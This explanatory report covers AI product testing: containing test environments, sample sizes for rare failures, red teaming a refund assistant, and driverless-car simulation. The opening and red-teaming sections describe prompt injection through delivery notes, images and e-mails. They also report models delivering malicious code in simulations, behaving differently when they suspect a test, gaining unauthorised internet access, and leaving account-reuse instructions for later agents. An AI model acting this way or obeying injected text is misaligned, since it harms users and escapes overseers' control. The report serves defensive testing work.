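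Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same type. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra described the tool results as fabricated in its reasoning, so it might behave differently with real ones. Newer Anthropic models rarely or never attacked, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, and the researchers could not tell whether this explained the low attack rates. Testers of any product with simulated tools should therefore search the traces for signs that the model suspected a simulation or test before they trust a clean result.

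A warning in the prompt is a weak form of containment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Testers also need to check that the isolation works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the cases. It missed the fourth because it left out a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access.

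UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its evaluations after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and revising its test designs. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends that testers work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, give it few permissions and only short-lived credentials, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

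That guidance is for tests of hacking ability, and a refund assistant without general internet access poses far less danger. It is more likely that a test refund will reach the real payment service or a test e-mail will reach a real customer. Before the first run, the tester can check that outside websites won't open from inside the test environment, and issue one refund to confirm that no money moves. The login should open only invented orders and expire the same evening, and all e-mail should go to the tester's own mailbox.

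### How many runs

Singapore AISI advises evaluators to name failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, such as showing one customer another's data. The tester hopes to see none, so the question is how many clean runs are enough. If each run fails with probability p and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the desired confidence c and solving for n gives

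n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

| True failure rate | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99.99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 88 |
| 1% | 299 | 917 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,206 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,099 |

Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 runs, not the roughly 10,000 prompts that IMDA gives in a footnote to its Starter Kit. Although 10,000 runs would produce one failure on average, the probability of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. IMDA uses its figure to argue that brute-force testing may be impractical, and the correct figure strengthens that argument.

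The same formula shows what a clean result proves. With c at 95%, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate above which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one. Two hundred clean runs give an upper bound of 1.5%, so a shop with 2,000 refund conversations a day could still get 30 wrong. Samples of that size are good for finding common faults but provide little information about rare ones.

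The upper bound rises to about 4.7/n if one run fails and 6.3/n if two fail. A developer who fixes the fault has to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different product.

The test needs about 37,000 runs instead of 30,000 if the checking program notices only 80% of failures. If an employee must spend 30 seconds approving each run, 92,000 runs take 767 hours of their time. The tester would have to replace the employee with a program, and the result would no longer cover human mistakes.

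### Why repeats are not new cases

The formulas assume independent runs, and repeating one prompt breaks that assumption. Suppose 1% of customers' phrasings of a claim always lead to a wrong refund and the rest never do. A tester who tries 299 randomly chosen phrasings has a 95% chance of finding a bad one, but a tester who sends one randomly chosen phrasing 299 times has only a 1% chance.

Real products fall between the extremes, because a risky phrasing may fail in some runs and not in others. Survey statisticians handle this with a correction for clustered samples. If a tester sends k prompts m times each, and ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same prompt, the runs are worth about

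km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 prompts sent ten times each with ρ = 0.5, this gives 1,000 / 5.5 ≈ 182. The upper bound after a clean result is then about 1.6%, not 0.3%. But a tester who has seen no failures has no data from which to estimate ρ. The cautious choice is to count only the 100 prompts, for an upper bound of 3%. Even this says something about customers only if the prompts resemble a random sample of what customers write, which tests written from a hazard list do not.

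Repeating a case is still useful for measuring how consistently the product handles it, and IMDA recommends several runs on at least part of the test set for this purpose.

Runs on different prompts can also be dependent if one run leaves something behind for the next. During the UK AISI test, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. In the refund assistant, a pending refund or a stored note from one run could change the next, so the tester has to restore the orders and clear the memory between runs.

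## Red teaming a product through the surfaces its users see

Red teaming can turn up hazards that the hazard analysis missed, because the testers choose each attempt in light of the last result instead of working through a list. The procedure has eight steps:

1. Choose a harm to look for, such as a refund that the shop does not owe.
2. List every surface, meaning every place where someone other than the developers can put text, images, sound or files into the product.
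3. Decide whom to imitate, such as a fraudster or a confused customer.
4. Probe the surfaces, changing the approach after each result.
5. Repeat whatever worked, from the same starting state, to find out how often it works.
6. Grade its severity.
7. Report it to someone who can get it fixed.
8. Test again after the fix.

Microsoft's red team had carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 AI products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They break each finding down into five parts, which for an invented finding in the refund assistant might be:

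| Part | Meaning | Refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | Staging copy with all filters on |
| Actor | The person whom the tester imitates | Customer who wants money that the shop does not owe |
| Techniques | How the actor goes about it | Instructions to the model in a delivery note |
| Weakness | What makes the attack possible | The model cannot tell the note from the shop's own instructions |
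| Impact | The harm that follows | The shop pays a false claim |

Impact comes last in the scheme, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with it and working backwards to how someone could cause it. The losses from the hazard analysis are the starting points.

### Surfaces and prompt injection

If the shop accepts photos, e-mails and phone calls as well as chat messages, the refund assistant has at least seven surfaces:

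| Surface | Who can write to it | Route to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Customer | Through the input filter |
| Photo of the damage | Customer | Past the input filter, if it reads only text |
| E-mail to the shop | Anyone | Through the input filter, perhaps without the attachments |
| Phone call | Anyone | As a transcript, with speech-recognition errors |
| Manufacturer's web page on returns | Manufacturer, or someone who has hacked the page | Through the policy retriever |
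| Shared policy document | Shop's staff | Through the policy retriever |
| Account settings, such as a delivery note | Customer | Through the order lookup |

Text from web pages, policy documents and account settings bypasses the input filter, and a tester who uses only the chat window would miss this gap.

Anyone who controls text that reaches the model can attempt prompt injection, which means inserting instructions that the model follows instead of its developer's or user's. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model, for example in the chat window. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines indirect prompt injection as embedding the instructions in content that an agent retrieves, such as a document, a support ticket or a web page.

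When an attack is hidden in content the product processes, the user is often a victim. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises e-mails. A scammer sends an e-mail containing hidden instructions, and the assistant puts a malicious link in the summary. The attack works because language models often fail to distinguish instructions from the data they are supposed to process.

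One surface can be much weaker than another even if the same model is behind both. In one of Microsoft's tests, a model usually refused to produce illegal content when the request came as text, but often complied when the instructions were in an image. This is a reason to test the refund assistant's photo upload separately.

Settings are another weak point. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 128 simulated tasks. Each task was harmless, but some of the material the agent had to work with contained a malicious instruction. The agents ran in three scaffolds. A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software that gives a model prompts, tools, memory and a loop in which to act. In all three, attacks succeeded most often while the agent was configuring connections, credentials and policies. If the shop's staff let the assistant change its own settings by following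 an outside guide, the guide belongs on the list of surfaces too.

If a product has no voice channel, the tester should record that surface as absent rather than as passed. *HarnessSafe* (2026), a benchmark of 328 cases for seven scaffolds, likewise doesn't count an attack path as safe if the scaffold doesn't support it.

### Whom to imitate and what to try

Ordinary users can cause harm by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when a user triggers it unintentionally than when an attacker forces it, yet most research assumes an attacker. In the refund assistant, an honest customer who mixes up two orders or changes their mind halfway through a claim could receive the wrong amount.

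Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple attacks first. More complex attacks use a model's internal values to calculate which changes to the input will produce the desired output. They need a lot of computation and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. In Microsoft's operations, hand-written prompts often worked just as well and sometimes better. This is a judgement from experience, not a controlled comparison, but it fits the refund assistant, where a fraudster has only a customer's access.

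In another of Microsoft's cases, the weakness was a video-processing application's outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used program for converting media files. An attacker could have used a specially made video file to make the application's server send requests to internal systems that outsiders cannot reach. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. A team that had only sent prompts to the model would have missed the flaw. In the refund assistant, the software that opens customers' photos may also have flaws.

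### Repetition, severity and reporting

A single success shows that an attack is possible, but testers have to repeat the attack to estimate how often it works. Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times when it tested an image generator for gender bias. If an attack on the refund assistant works in 4 of 50 runs, the observed success rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 19%.

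Attackers can repeat their attempts too. At 8% per attempt, someone who makes ten independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57%.

A low success rate is therefore not very reassuring unless the shop limits the number of attempts, for instance by sending an account's claims to an employee after two refusals.

An attack's severity depends on the harm it could cause, how many people it could affect, how much effort it takes and where it is stopped. If an injected instruction leads the model to request a false refund of $240, an employee can still reject it, but a false refund of $150 is paid immediately. *HarnessSafe* records the stage at which each attack was contained, because developers cannot identify which defence to repair from the final outcome alone.

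The report should contain the five parts of Microsoft's scheme, the success rate and the trace. It should go to someone responsible for the whole product, since the owner of a single component may not see a fault. *How prompt injection broke Nvidia's sandboxed OpenClaw agent*, from bdtechtalks, gives an example. After the security company Lasso reported attacks on an agent in Nvidia's sandbox, Nvidia replied that the attacks fell outside its bug bounty programme because the sandbox had behaved as configured.

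Organisations also need to act on red-teaming findings. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, call red teaming "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the findings, fixes the important problems and checks that the fixes don't cause new ones. This report covers retesting methods later.

### Results from agents and public exercises

Four of the five cases that Microsoft published in January 2025 concerned the words or images a model produced. Since then, attention has moved towards what agents do. In the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list resilience to attack among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and call for research on defences against prompt injection and on red teaming several agents together. Testing tools also cover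 more of the product. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes a system that scans an agent's infrastructure and tool servers for flaws and tests the model with about 7,000 harmful prompts.

Bai and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold. Depending on the combination, attacks succeeded in 12.6% to 80.9% of runs, while the agents completed 75.0% to 97.6% of the harmless tasks. In OpenClaw, a popular open-source scaffold, 59% of runs ended with the user's task done and the agent compromised, and a tester who only checked whether the user got a good answer would count those runs as passes.

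The agents often noticed the danger. With the model GLM-5.2 in OpenClaw, they identified a security risk in 92.2% of runs, yet 54.7% of attacks succeeded. In at least 46.9% of runs, therefore, the agent identified a risk and the attack still succeeded, so a warning in the trace doesn't prove that the product is safe. The figures are approximate because a language model graded the runs. It agreed with fixed checks on attack success in 89.7% of a sample, and with human graders on risk detection in 85.7%.

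Competitions show what many attackers can achieve. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports on a competition that CAISI held with the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. More capable models were not consistently more robust. If each attempt took two minutes, the participants spent over 8,000 hours, far more than a shop could spend on testing.

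Public exercises can also find harms that a company's own staff overlook. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) repeats the criticism that in-house teams are often too alike, know too much about the test and rely on the developer's categories of harm. It describes three exercises held in 2024. The first enrolled 457 US residents to test a meal planner, a travel adviser and a film guide. The second drew its testers from the 30 highest scorers in the first and examined office software from four companies. The third covered nine countries and languages, mostly in Asia, and looked for cultural bias. The paper gives no failure rates for any of them, so it is better evidence for using varied testers than for any conclusion about the products.

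A single safeguard's failure rate can differ from that of the whole product. In a component test, Lasso Security found that BrowseSafe, a filter that the search company Perplexity made to detect prompt injection in web pages, marked 36% of malicious inputs as safe. In a complete browsing product, the model might ignore some of the instructions that the filter misses, and other safeguards might block the resulting actions.

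### The effect of the scaffold

*AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, August 2026) reports that scaffolds can affect red teaming results as much as the underlying model does. It covers a study by Lasso, which sells automated red teaming (Elkaim, 2026, *Introducing Lasso's Expanded Automated AI Red Teaming*). The study varied the attacker's scaffold, not the product's.

TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models acted as attackers in each of two scaffolds, one open-source and one from Anthropic. Each of the ten combinations made 100 attacks on simulated applications, with the same instructions, targets and attack tool. Averaged over the models, the two scaffolds performed about equally well.

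Some models had large differences between scaffolds that the averages did not show. Kimi K2.6 succeeded 22 times in the open-source scaffold and once in Anthropic's. The software that translated between Anthropic's scaffold and other companies' models had cut its attacks short, to an average of 1.0 turn instead of 14.3. DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded about equally often in both scaffolds, but was better at extracting system prompts in one and at eliciting harmful content in the other. Claude Sonnet 5's results hardly differed between the two.

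The largest gap came from a compatibility problem, so it is weak support for the claim that scaffolds matter as much as models. The problem still matters to testers, because a broken attack tool makes a product look safe even if it isn't. Request format also mattered. On four tasks, a content filter blocked about 20 attacks from one scaffold and none from the other, although the prompts were identical.

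Bai and colleagues' results are better evidence about the product's own scaffold. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded with the four models they ran in all three scaffolds. The averages are calculated from their figures.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Nanobot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9 | 65.6 | 55.2 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 65.4 | 37.3 | 52.2 |
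| GLM-5.2 | 54.7 | 23.8 | 12.6 | 30.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2 | 14.8 | 26.8 | 24.3 |
| Average | 55.2 | 42.4 | 33.0 | 43.5 |

The averages differ by 22 points between the best and worst scaffolds and by 43 points between the best and worst models, so in this sample the scaffold had about half as much effect as the model. But averages can mislead a developer choosing a specific combination of scaffold and model. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in Nanobot. In OpenClaw, attacks on it succeeded more than four times as often as in Nanobot, and MiniMax M3 was safer.

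Released coding agents show the same dependence. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) tested them on projects whose setup instructions led to untrustworthy software. In one scenario, the same model caught the attack in 10 of 10 runs with one scaffold and 9 of 30 with another. In a variant of that scenario, the first scaffold caught 0 of 10 and the second 10 of 10, so neither was consistently safer. The study also included harmless projects, and no agent raised a false alarm on them. This control is worth copying because, without it, an agent that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

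Studies of ability disagree about how much the scaffold matters. *How good is your harness?*, presented at ICML in 2026, found that on a benchmark of command-line tasks, choosing the best scaffold improved results about as much as choosing the best model. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) found that in coding results from the company Ramp, a generic scaffold lowered some models' scores by 9.8 percentage points but had little or no effect on the strongest models. Neither result is strong evidence about resistance to attack. For the refund assistant, the safest course is to red-team the exact combination of model and scaffold that customers use and to repeat the work if either changes.

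### Human and automated red teaming

Programs can try many variants of an attack quickly, but people are better at deciding which attacks are worth trying. Microsoft's team built a tool, PyRIT, that rewrites prompts, runs attack strategies and scores the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues say it covers more risks than they could by hand, but they still rely on people to set priorities, design attacks on whole systems and recognise new kinds of harm. They also found language models unreliable as judges in specialised fields such as medicine. An experienced customer-service employee at the shop probably knows more about refund fraud than any general set of attack prompts covers.

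Fixed sets of prompts are also weak tests because a defence can stop known attacks but fail against slightly different ones. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which human red-teamers got past all twelve defences tested. Automated attacks can adapt too, but many tests send only one message per attack. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) compared these single-message tests with longer conversations and found that the two ranked models differently.

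Attack programs should not be used to judge whether their own attacks succeeded. In Lasso's study, the programs reported 303 successes, of which 155 were false, and missed 30 real ones. Their reports had a precision of 49% and a recall of 83%, and would have put the success rate at about 42% when it was 25%. Michael Sromin, an engineer at Lasso, recommends planting a secret in the product and searching the output for the exact text, which he says has "zero judgment error". This is true when the search finds a match, but it misses secrets that the model translates or paraphrases. In the refund assistant, the tester could plant an invented customer's phone number, search every reply for it, and have a person read a sample of the replies without a match.

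A practical way to divide the work is to have people look for attacks for a day or two, then have a program run a hundred variants of each one that worked.

### Discovery, rates and clean results

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teamers look mainly for flaws in models and neglect how models, users and surroundings interact. They want red teaming to begin before development, with questions such as whether the product needs AI and what it must never do. Newer tests of scaffolds and tools address part of this criticism, but people are also part of the product. With the managers' agreement, a red team could add false claims to the approval queue on a busy day and count how many of them the employees approve.

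Another objection is that red teams produce anecdotes rather than success rates. The AI Now Institute, for example, built an attack that could run unauthorised code when a user asked either of two released coding agents to check someone else's software for flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. These cases prove that the attacks are possible, but they do not show how often the attacks would succeed or which product is safer.

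Bullwinkel and colleagues reply that benchmarks compare models on harms already defined, whereas red teams look for new harms and harms specific to one product. This is a good answer when the goal is to find harms, and one convincing demonstration may be enough to justify a fix. But a company that must choose between two fixes, or decide whether to launch, needs to know how often attacks succeed. The red team can measure this by turning each finding into a repeatable test, though attacks selected because they worked will have a higher success rate than attacks in general.

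A clean result is harder to interpret. Suppose a team makes 400 different attempts to obtain a false refund and none succeeds. The formula for clean runs would give an upper bound of 0.75% on the success rate, but it assumes the attempts are a random sample, and fraudsters learn from refusals and share whatever works.

The result does show that this team, with its skills, time and level of access, found no way to obtain a false refund from this version of the product. If the team resembled likely attackers, this suggests that an attack would take those attackers at least as much effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the aim of security as making attacks cost more than they bring in. For the shop, what an attack brings in is the total from every order on which a fraudster can reuse the method.

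The testers also need to rule out a faulty test. They can check the traces to confirm that the attacks reached the model and lasted several turns. They can also run the same attacks on a staging copy with a known weakness, such as a refund tool that accepts any order number. If the attacks fail there too, the clean result is weak evidence that the product is safe.

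## How driverless cars are tested in simulation

A red team might attack the refund assistant a few hundred times in a week. A driverless car has to handle far more situations than any team could stage, and some are too dangerous to stage at all. Developers therefore do much of their safety testing in simulators, which are programs that imitate the road, the car's sensors and other traffic.

### Why recordings are not enough

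*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists perception, prediction, planning and control as the four main components of traditional driving software. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lasers into a description of what is around the car. Prediction estimates how other road users will move, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering, braking and acceleration. Many newer systems learn these tasks together.

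Developers can test each component on recordings of real drives. To test perception, they might count how many of the pedestrians in a video the software finds. But Guan and colleagues warn that such scores may have little to do with good planning. In a simple count, missing a pedestrian who is walking away from the road lowers the score as much as missing one who is about to step off the kerb.

Tests on recorded drives also miss errors that build up. An open-loop test scores the software's outputs against recorded inputs, which do not react to those outputs. In a closed-loop test, the surroundings react to what the car does. Suppose the software steers the car on a heading half a degree too far left at 15 metres per second. After four seconds, the car is 0.5 metres off its line. An open-loop test that scores four seconds at a time never shows a larger error, because each new test starts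 from where the human driver was. In a closed-loop test, the car continues from where the software has steered it. If the software doesn't correct the error, the car is 2.6 metres off its line after twenty seconds and probably in the next lane.

Driving software that learned by imitating human drivers has seen few examples of a car out of position. It may therefore fail to correct an error, and one mistake makes the next more likely. A tester can miss the same problem in a refund assistant by scoring its replies against recorded conversations, because the recorded customer still gives the right order number when the assistant asks for the wrong one.

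### How well open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares driving systems' scores on recordings with their scores in closed-loop simulation, using published results rather than new tests. The closed-loop score is the share of a route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but commits both offences scores 1 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42.

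The simplest open-loop measure is the distance between the path that the software plans and the path that the human driver took. A newer composite score adds safety checks:

score = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12.

Because the first two terms multiply the rest, a system that causes a collision or leaves the road loses most or all of its score. The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the systems in the same order, −1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

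| Open-loop measure | Systems | Rank correlation with the driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| Composite score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Progress alone | 8 | 0.83 |
| Staying on the road alone | 8 | 0.71 |
| Time to collision alone | 8 | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions alone | 8 | 0.45 |

A smaller distance is better, so a perfect predictor would score −1 in the first row. The −0.36 is in the right direction, but with seven systems it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). The usual formula gives only −0.14 for the seven pairs of scores in the paper. The system with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score.

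The driving score in simulation rewards progress as well as avoiding collisions, so the 0.45 for collisions does not prove that collision avoidance on recordings is a poor guide to collision avoidance in simulation. SafeDrive, the system with the best collision score, came only fifth of eight in the simulator, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its caution. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses little in a four-second recording, but over a whole route it may miss a green light, fall behind schedule and run out of time. The collision scores also ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5 out of 100, which makes it hard to tell good systems from bad ones.

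Eight systems are too few for precise estimates. A standard approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.55 to 0.98 for the composite score and −0.37 to 0.88 for collisions. Repeated simulator runs of the same system can also differ by about five points, which is more than the gap between some systems ranked next to each other.

The paper also cites research by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Among systems of one design, errors in open-loop tests on recordings and failures in closed-loop simulation both fell as Waymo used more data and computing power. The relationship between the two did not hold across different designs. Open-loop tests are therefore more useful for comparing versions of one system than for choosing between designs. Developers comparing versions still need closed-loop tests to check that the relationship holds.

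### Building a set of scenarios

A closed-loop test needs situations for the car to drive through. In scenario-based testing, developers choose them in advance:

1. Define the operating conditions, such as the types of road, speeds, weather and hours in which the car will drive.
2. Gather dangerous situations from crash records, road data and expert analysis.
3. Vary their parameters, such as speeds, distances and what blocks the view.
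4. Run the complete driving software through every variant.
5. Compare the results with what a reference driver would have achieved.

In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) describe how their employer, Waymo, tested its cars in simulation before launching driverless taxis in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests cover conflicts that other road users start, for example by running a red light. Waymo assumes in these tests that the car's sensors work, so it relies on other methods for sensor failures.

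Waymo already had scenarios from its service in the Phoenix suburbs. The new operating conditions, in San Francisco, included light-rail crossings but no roundabouts, and a top speed limit of 30 miles per hour instead of 45. The engineers removed scenarios that no longer applied and searched their driving data for new dangers. They found eight to nine times as many pedestrians as in the suburbs, and the car was 50 times as likely to meet more than twenty pedestrians within ten seconds. They therefore added scenarios in which someone steps out of a crowd or jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck.

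Testing every combination of parameters is impossible. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰, or nearly 9.8 million, variants, so Waymo tests representative ones. For example, when a car pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, parked cars that block the view matter, but the number of lanes hardly does. Waymo also spends little effort on situations where the reference driver always or never avoids a crash, since testing them can't show whether a driver is good or bad.

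The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios, and 48% of them included a pedestrian or cyclist. According to Waymo, a new software version can run through thousands of scenarios within hours.

### The reference driver

Waymo's reference driver is a model of a sober person who keeps their eyes on the danger, with response times based on data from human drivers. In each scenario, Waymo simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, although a real driver would have to choose one. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

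To pass, Waymo's software must have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the reference driver in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios. It must also meet this standard for vehicles as a whole, and for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole, so good results with cars can't make up for bad results with cyclists.

The difficulty of the test depends on the response time Waymo gives the reference driver. A slower reference driver crashes more often and is easier to beat. Waymo sets it to respond faster to pedestrians and cyclists than to vehicles.

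The software passed, but Kusano and colleagues give no collision counts, so outsiders can't tell by how much. A lower count doesn't always mean better driving. One release had more simulated collisions than the previous version, even though it braked earlier and harder for pedestrians, whom the previous version had passed closely. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and did no further testing, because the release still met the criteria.

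The best evidence on scenario coverage comes from road tests. Waymo reviewed 419 cases in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation predicted a collision if the software had kept driving. The scenario set had no match for 106 of them (25%), even though it drew on years of testing. Of these, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways. Waymo reasonably concludes that the set already covered most conflicts and that feedback from the road is important. It added scenarios for the missing cases, so measuring the remaining gap would require a fresh sample.

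### From test results to a decision

Collision avoidance testing is only one of twelve criteria that Waymo uses to approve a release. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe them all. Five concern how the car is likely to drive:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Results in conflicts that others start, against a reference driver |
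| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, against human rates |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stopping, slowing and getting stranded, against targets |
| Rules of the road | Scores in groups of scenarios and rates of violations, against targets |
| High-severity assessment | Coverage of situations that could cause serious injury, and results in them |

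The other seven cover hazard analysis, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, the severity of software bugs, risk management, and monitoring after launch.

The limit on impeded progress prevents a car from passing the test by standing still. Similarly, the second-claim test of the refund assistant requires an exact payment so that the assistant cannot pass by paying nothing.

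Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Until then, readers can examine Waymo's methods but not how strict its limits are. An internal safety board approves both the targets and the release. It can approve a release with restrictions, such as a limit on total mileage or a gradual introduction, which reduces the harm if the predictions are wrong.

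### How many road miles would be enough

Waymo's collision avoidance scenarios don't include how often each one occurs, so the results can't be converted into a crash rate. Driving on real roads gives a crash rate directly, but measuring the rate of deaths this way takes too long. *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how long it would take (Kalra and Paddock, 2016).

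Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The earlier 3/n rule, with miles in place of runs, gives the distance that driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower:

n ≈ 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate were near the human rate, estimating it to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

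Less serious events are more common and need fewer miles:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

A large fleet can therefore show fairly quickly that it causes fewer injuries than human drivers, but a lower injury rate does not guarantee a lower death rate. The calculation also assumes that the software and operating conditions stay the same, yet developers release new versions long before any one version has driven 275 million miles. Testing on public roads also exposes the public to the risk being measured. Favarò and colleagues use road results after launch to check predictions made before it, not to replace them.

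### Importance sampling

Simulated miles are cheaper, but plain simulation of ordinary traffic also wastes most of its runs on uneventful driving. Suppose a crash has probability p in each simulated trip. After n independent trips, the relative standard error of the estimated crash rate is

√((1 − p) / (np)).

For a one-in-a-million crash and an error of 10%, n is about 1 / (10⁻⁶ × 0.1²), or 100 million trips.

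Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator. To correct for this, it weights each crash by the real-world probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the simulator.

Suppose a crash happens only if another car cuts in very close and then brakes hard. On the road, each of these happens on one trip in 1,000, independently of the other, so the crash has a probability of one in a million. The tester makes each happen on half of the simulated trips. A quarter of the trips now end in a crash, and each crash has the weight

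(0.001 / 0.5) × (0.001 / 0.5) = 0.000004.

The average over all trips is 0.25 × 0.000004 = 0.000001, which is the correct rate. Reducing the error to 10% now takes about 300 trips instead of 100 million.

The reduction in trips is this large only because the tester knew exactly what causes the crash. Suppose the car would also hit a ladder that falls from a truck, which also happens on one trip in a million. If the tester leaves falling ladders as rare in the simulator as on the road, 300 trips will almost certainly include none. The estimated crash rate will then be half the true rate, but the calculated error will still be about 10%. Testers can limit this risk by keeping some runs for ordinary traffic and for searches that do not assume a cause.

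Calculating the weights also requires knowing how often each condition occurs on the road. Similarly, the shop could make second claims more common when testing its refund assistant, but to estimate its losses it would need to know how often real customers make such claims.

### Checking the simulator against the track

Running more simulations does not correct errors in how the simulator models the world. Kusano and colleagues found that results for a complete driving system depend heavily on realistic sensor data. Waymo's most common method is therefore to stage a situation on a test track, record what the sensors detect, and replay the recording to new software. Engineers can move the other vehicles closer in the replay without endangering anyone. They generate the sensor data for situations that are too dangerous or impractical to stage.

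The simulator also has to reproduce the driving software's delays. It does not run in real time, so the software could otherwise finish its calculations before the next sensor data arrived and react faster than it would on the road. Waymo therefore gives each software module a delay that the module exceeds only 5% of the time in real driving.

In one of Waymo's two main checks on the simulator, engineers ran the complete evaluation about ten times with the same software to see how much chance affects the results. In 95% of comparisons, a group's score changed by no more than 1.5% of its scenarios for collisions, and 0.6% for serious injury events. This shows that the simulator gives consistent results, but not that those results are accurate.

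For the other check, engineers repeat about 70 scenarios on a test track before each launch of a driverless service, using the same software, with dummies as pedestrians and cyclists. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track. In most runs, the simulated car must also always be level with or ahead of the real one, meaning it doesn't brake sooner.

The check guards against a simulator that makes the software look safer than it is, but it has gaps. Seventy scenarios are about 0.5% of the set. Because the car may hit its target, the engineers can use only soft dummies and cannot check high-speed conflicts with other vehicles. Totals can also agree by chance. If the simulator and the track each produced five collisions, but in different scenarios, the totals would match even though the simulator had been wrong ten times. Counting the scenarios in which the two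 disagree would be a stricter test.

Simulations can also misrepresent how other road users would react. If the car being tested cuts in front of another car in a replay, the other car stays on its recorded path, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve. Waymo's collision avoidance tests also do not estimate whether a sudden stop would lead to a second collision, such as with a car behind. A car that brakes hard too readily could therefore do better in these tests than on a busy road.

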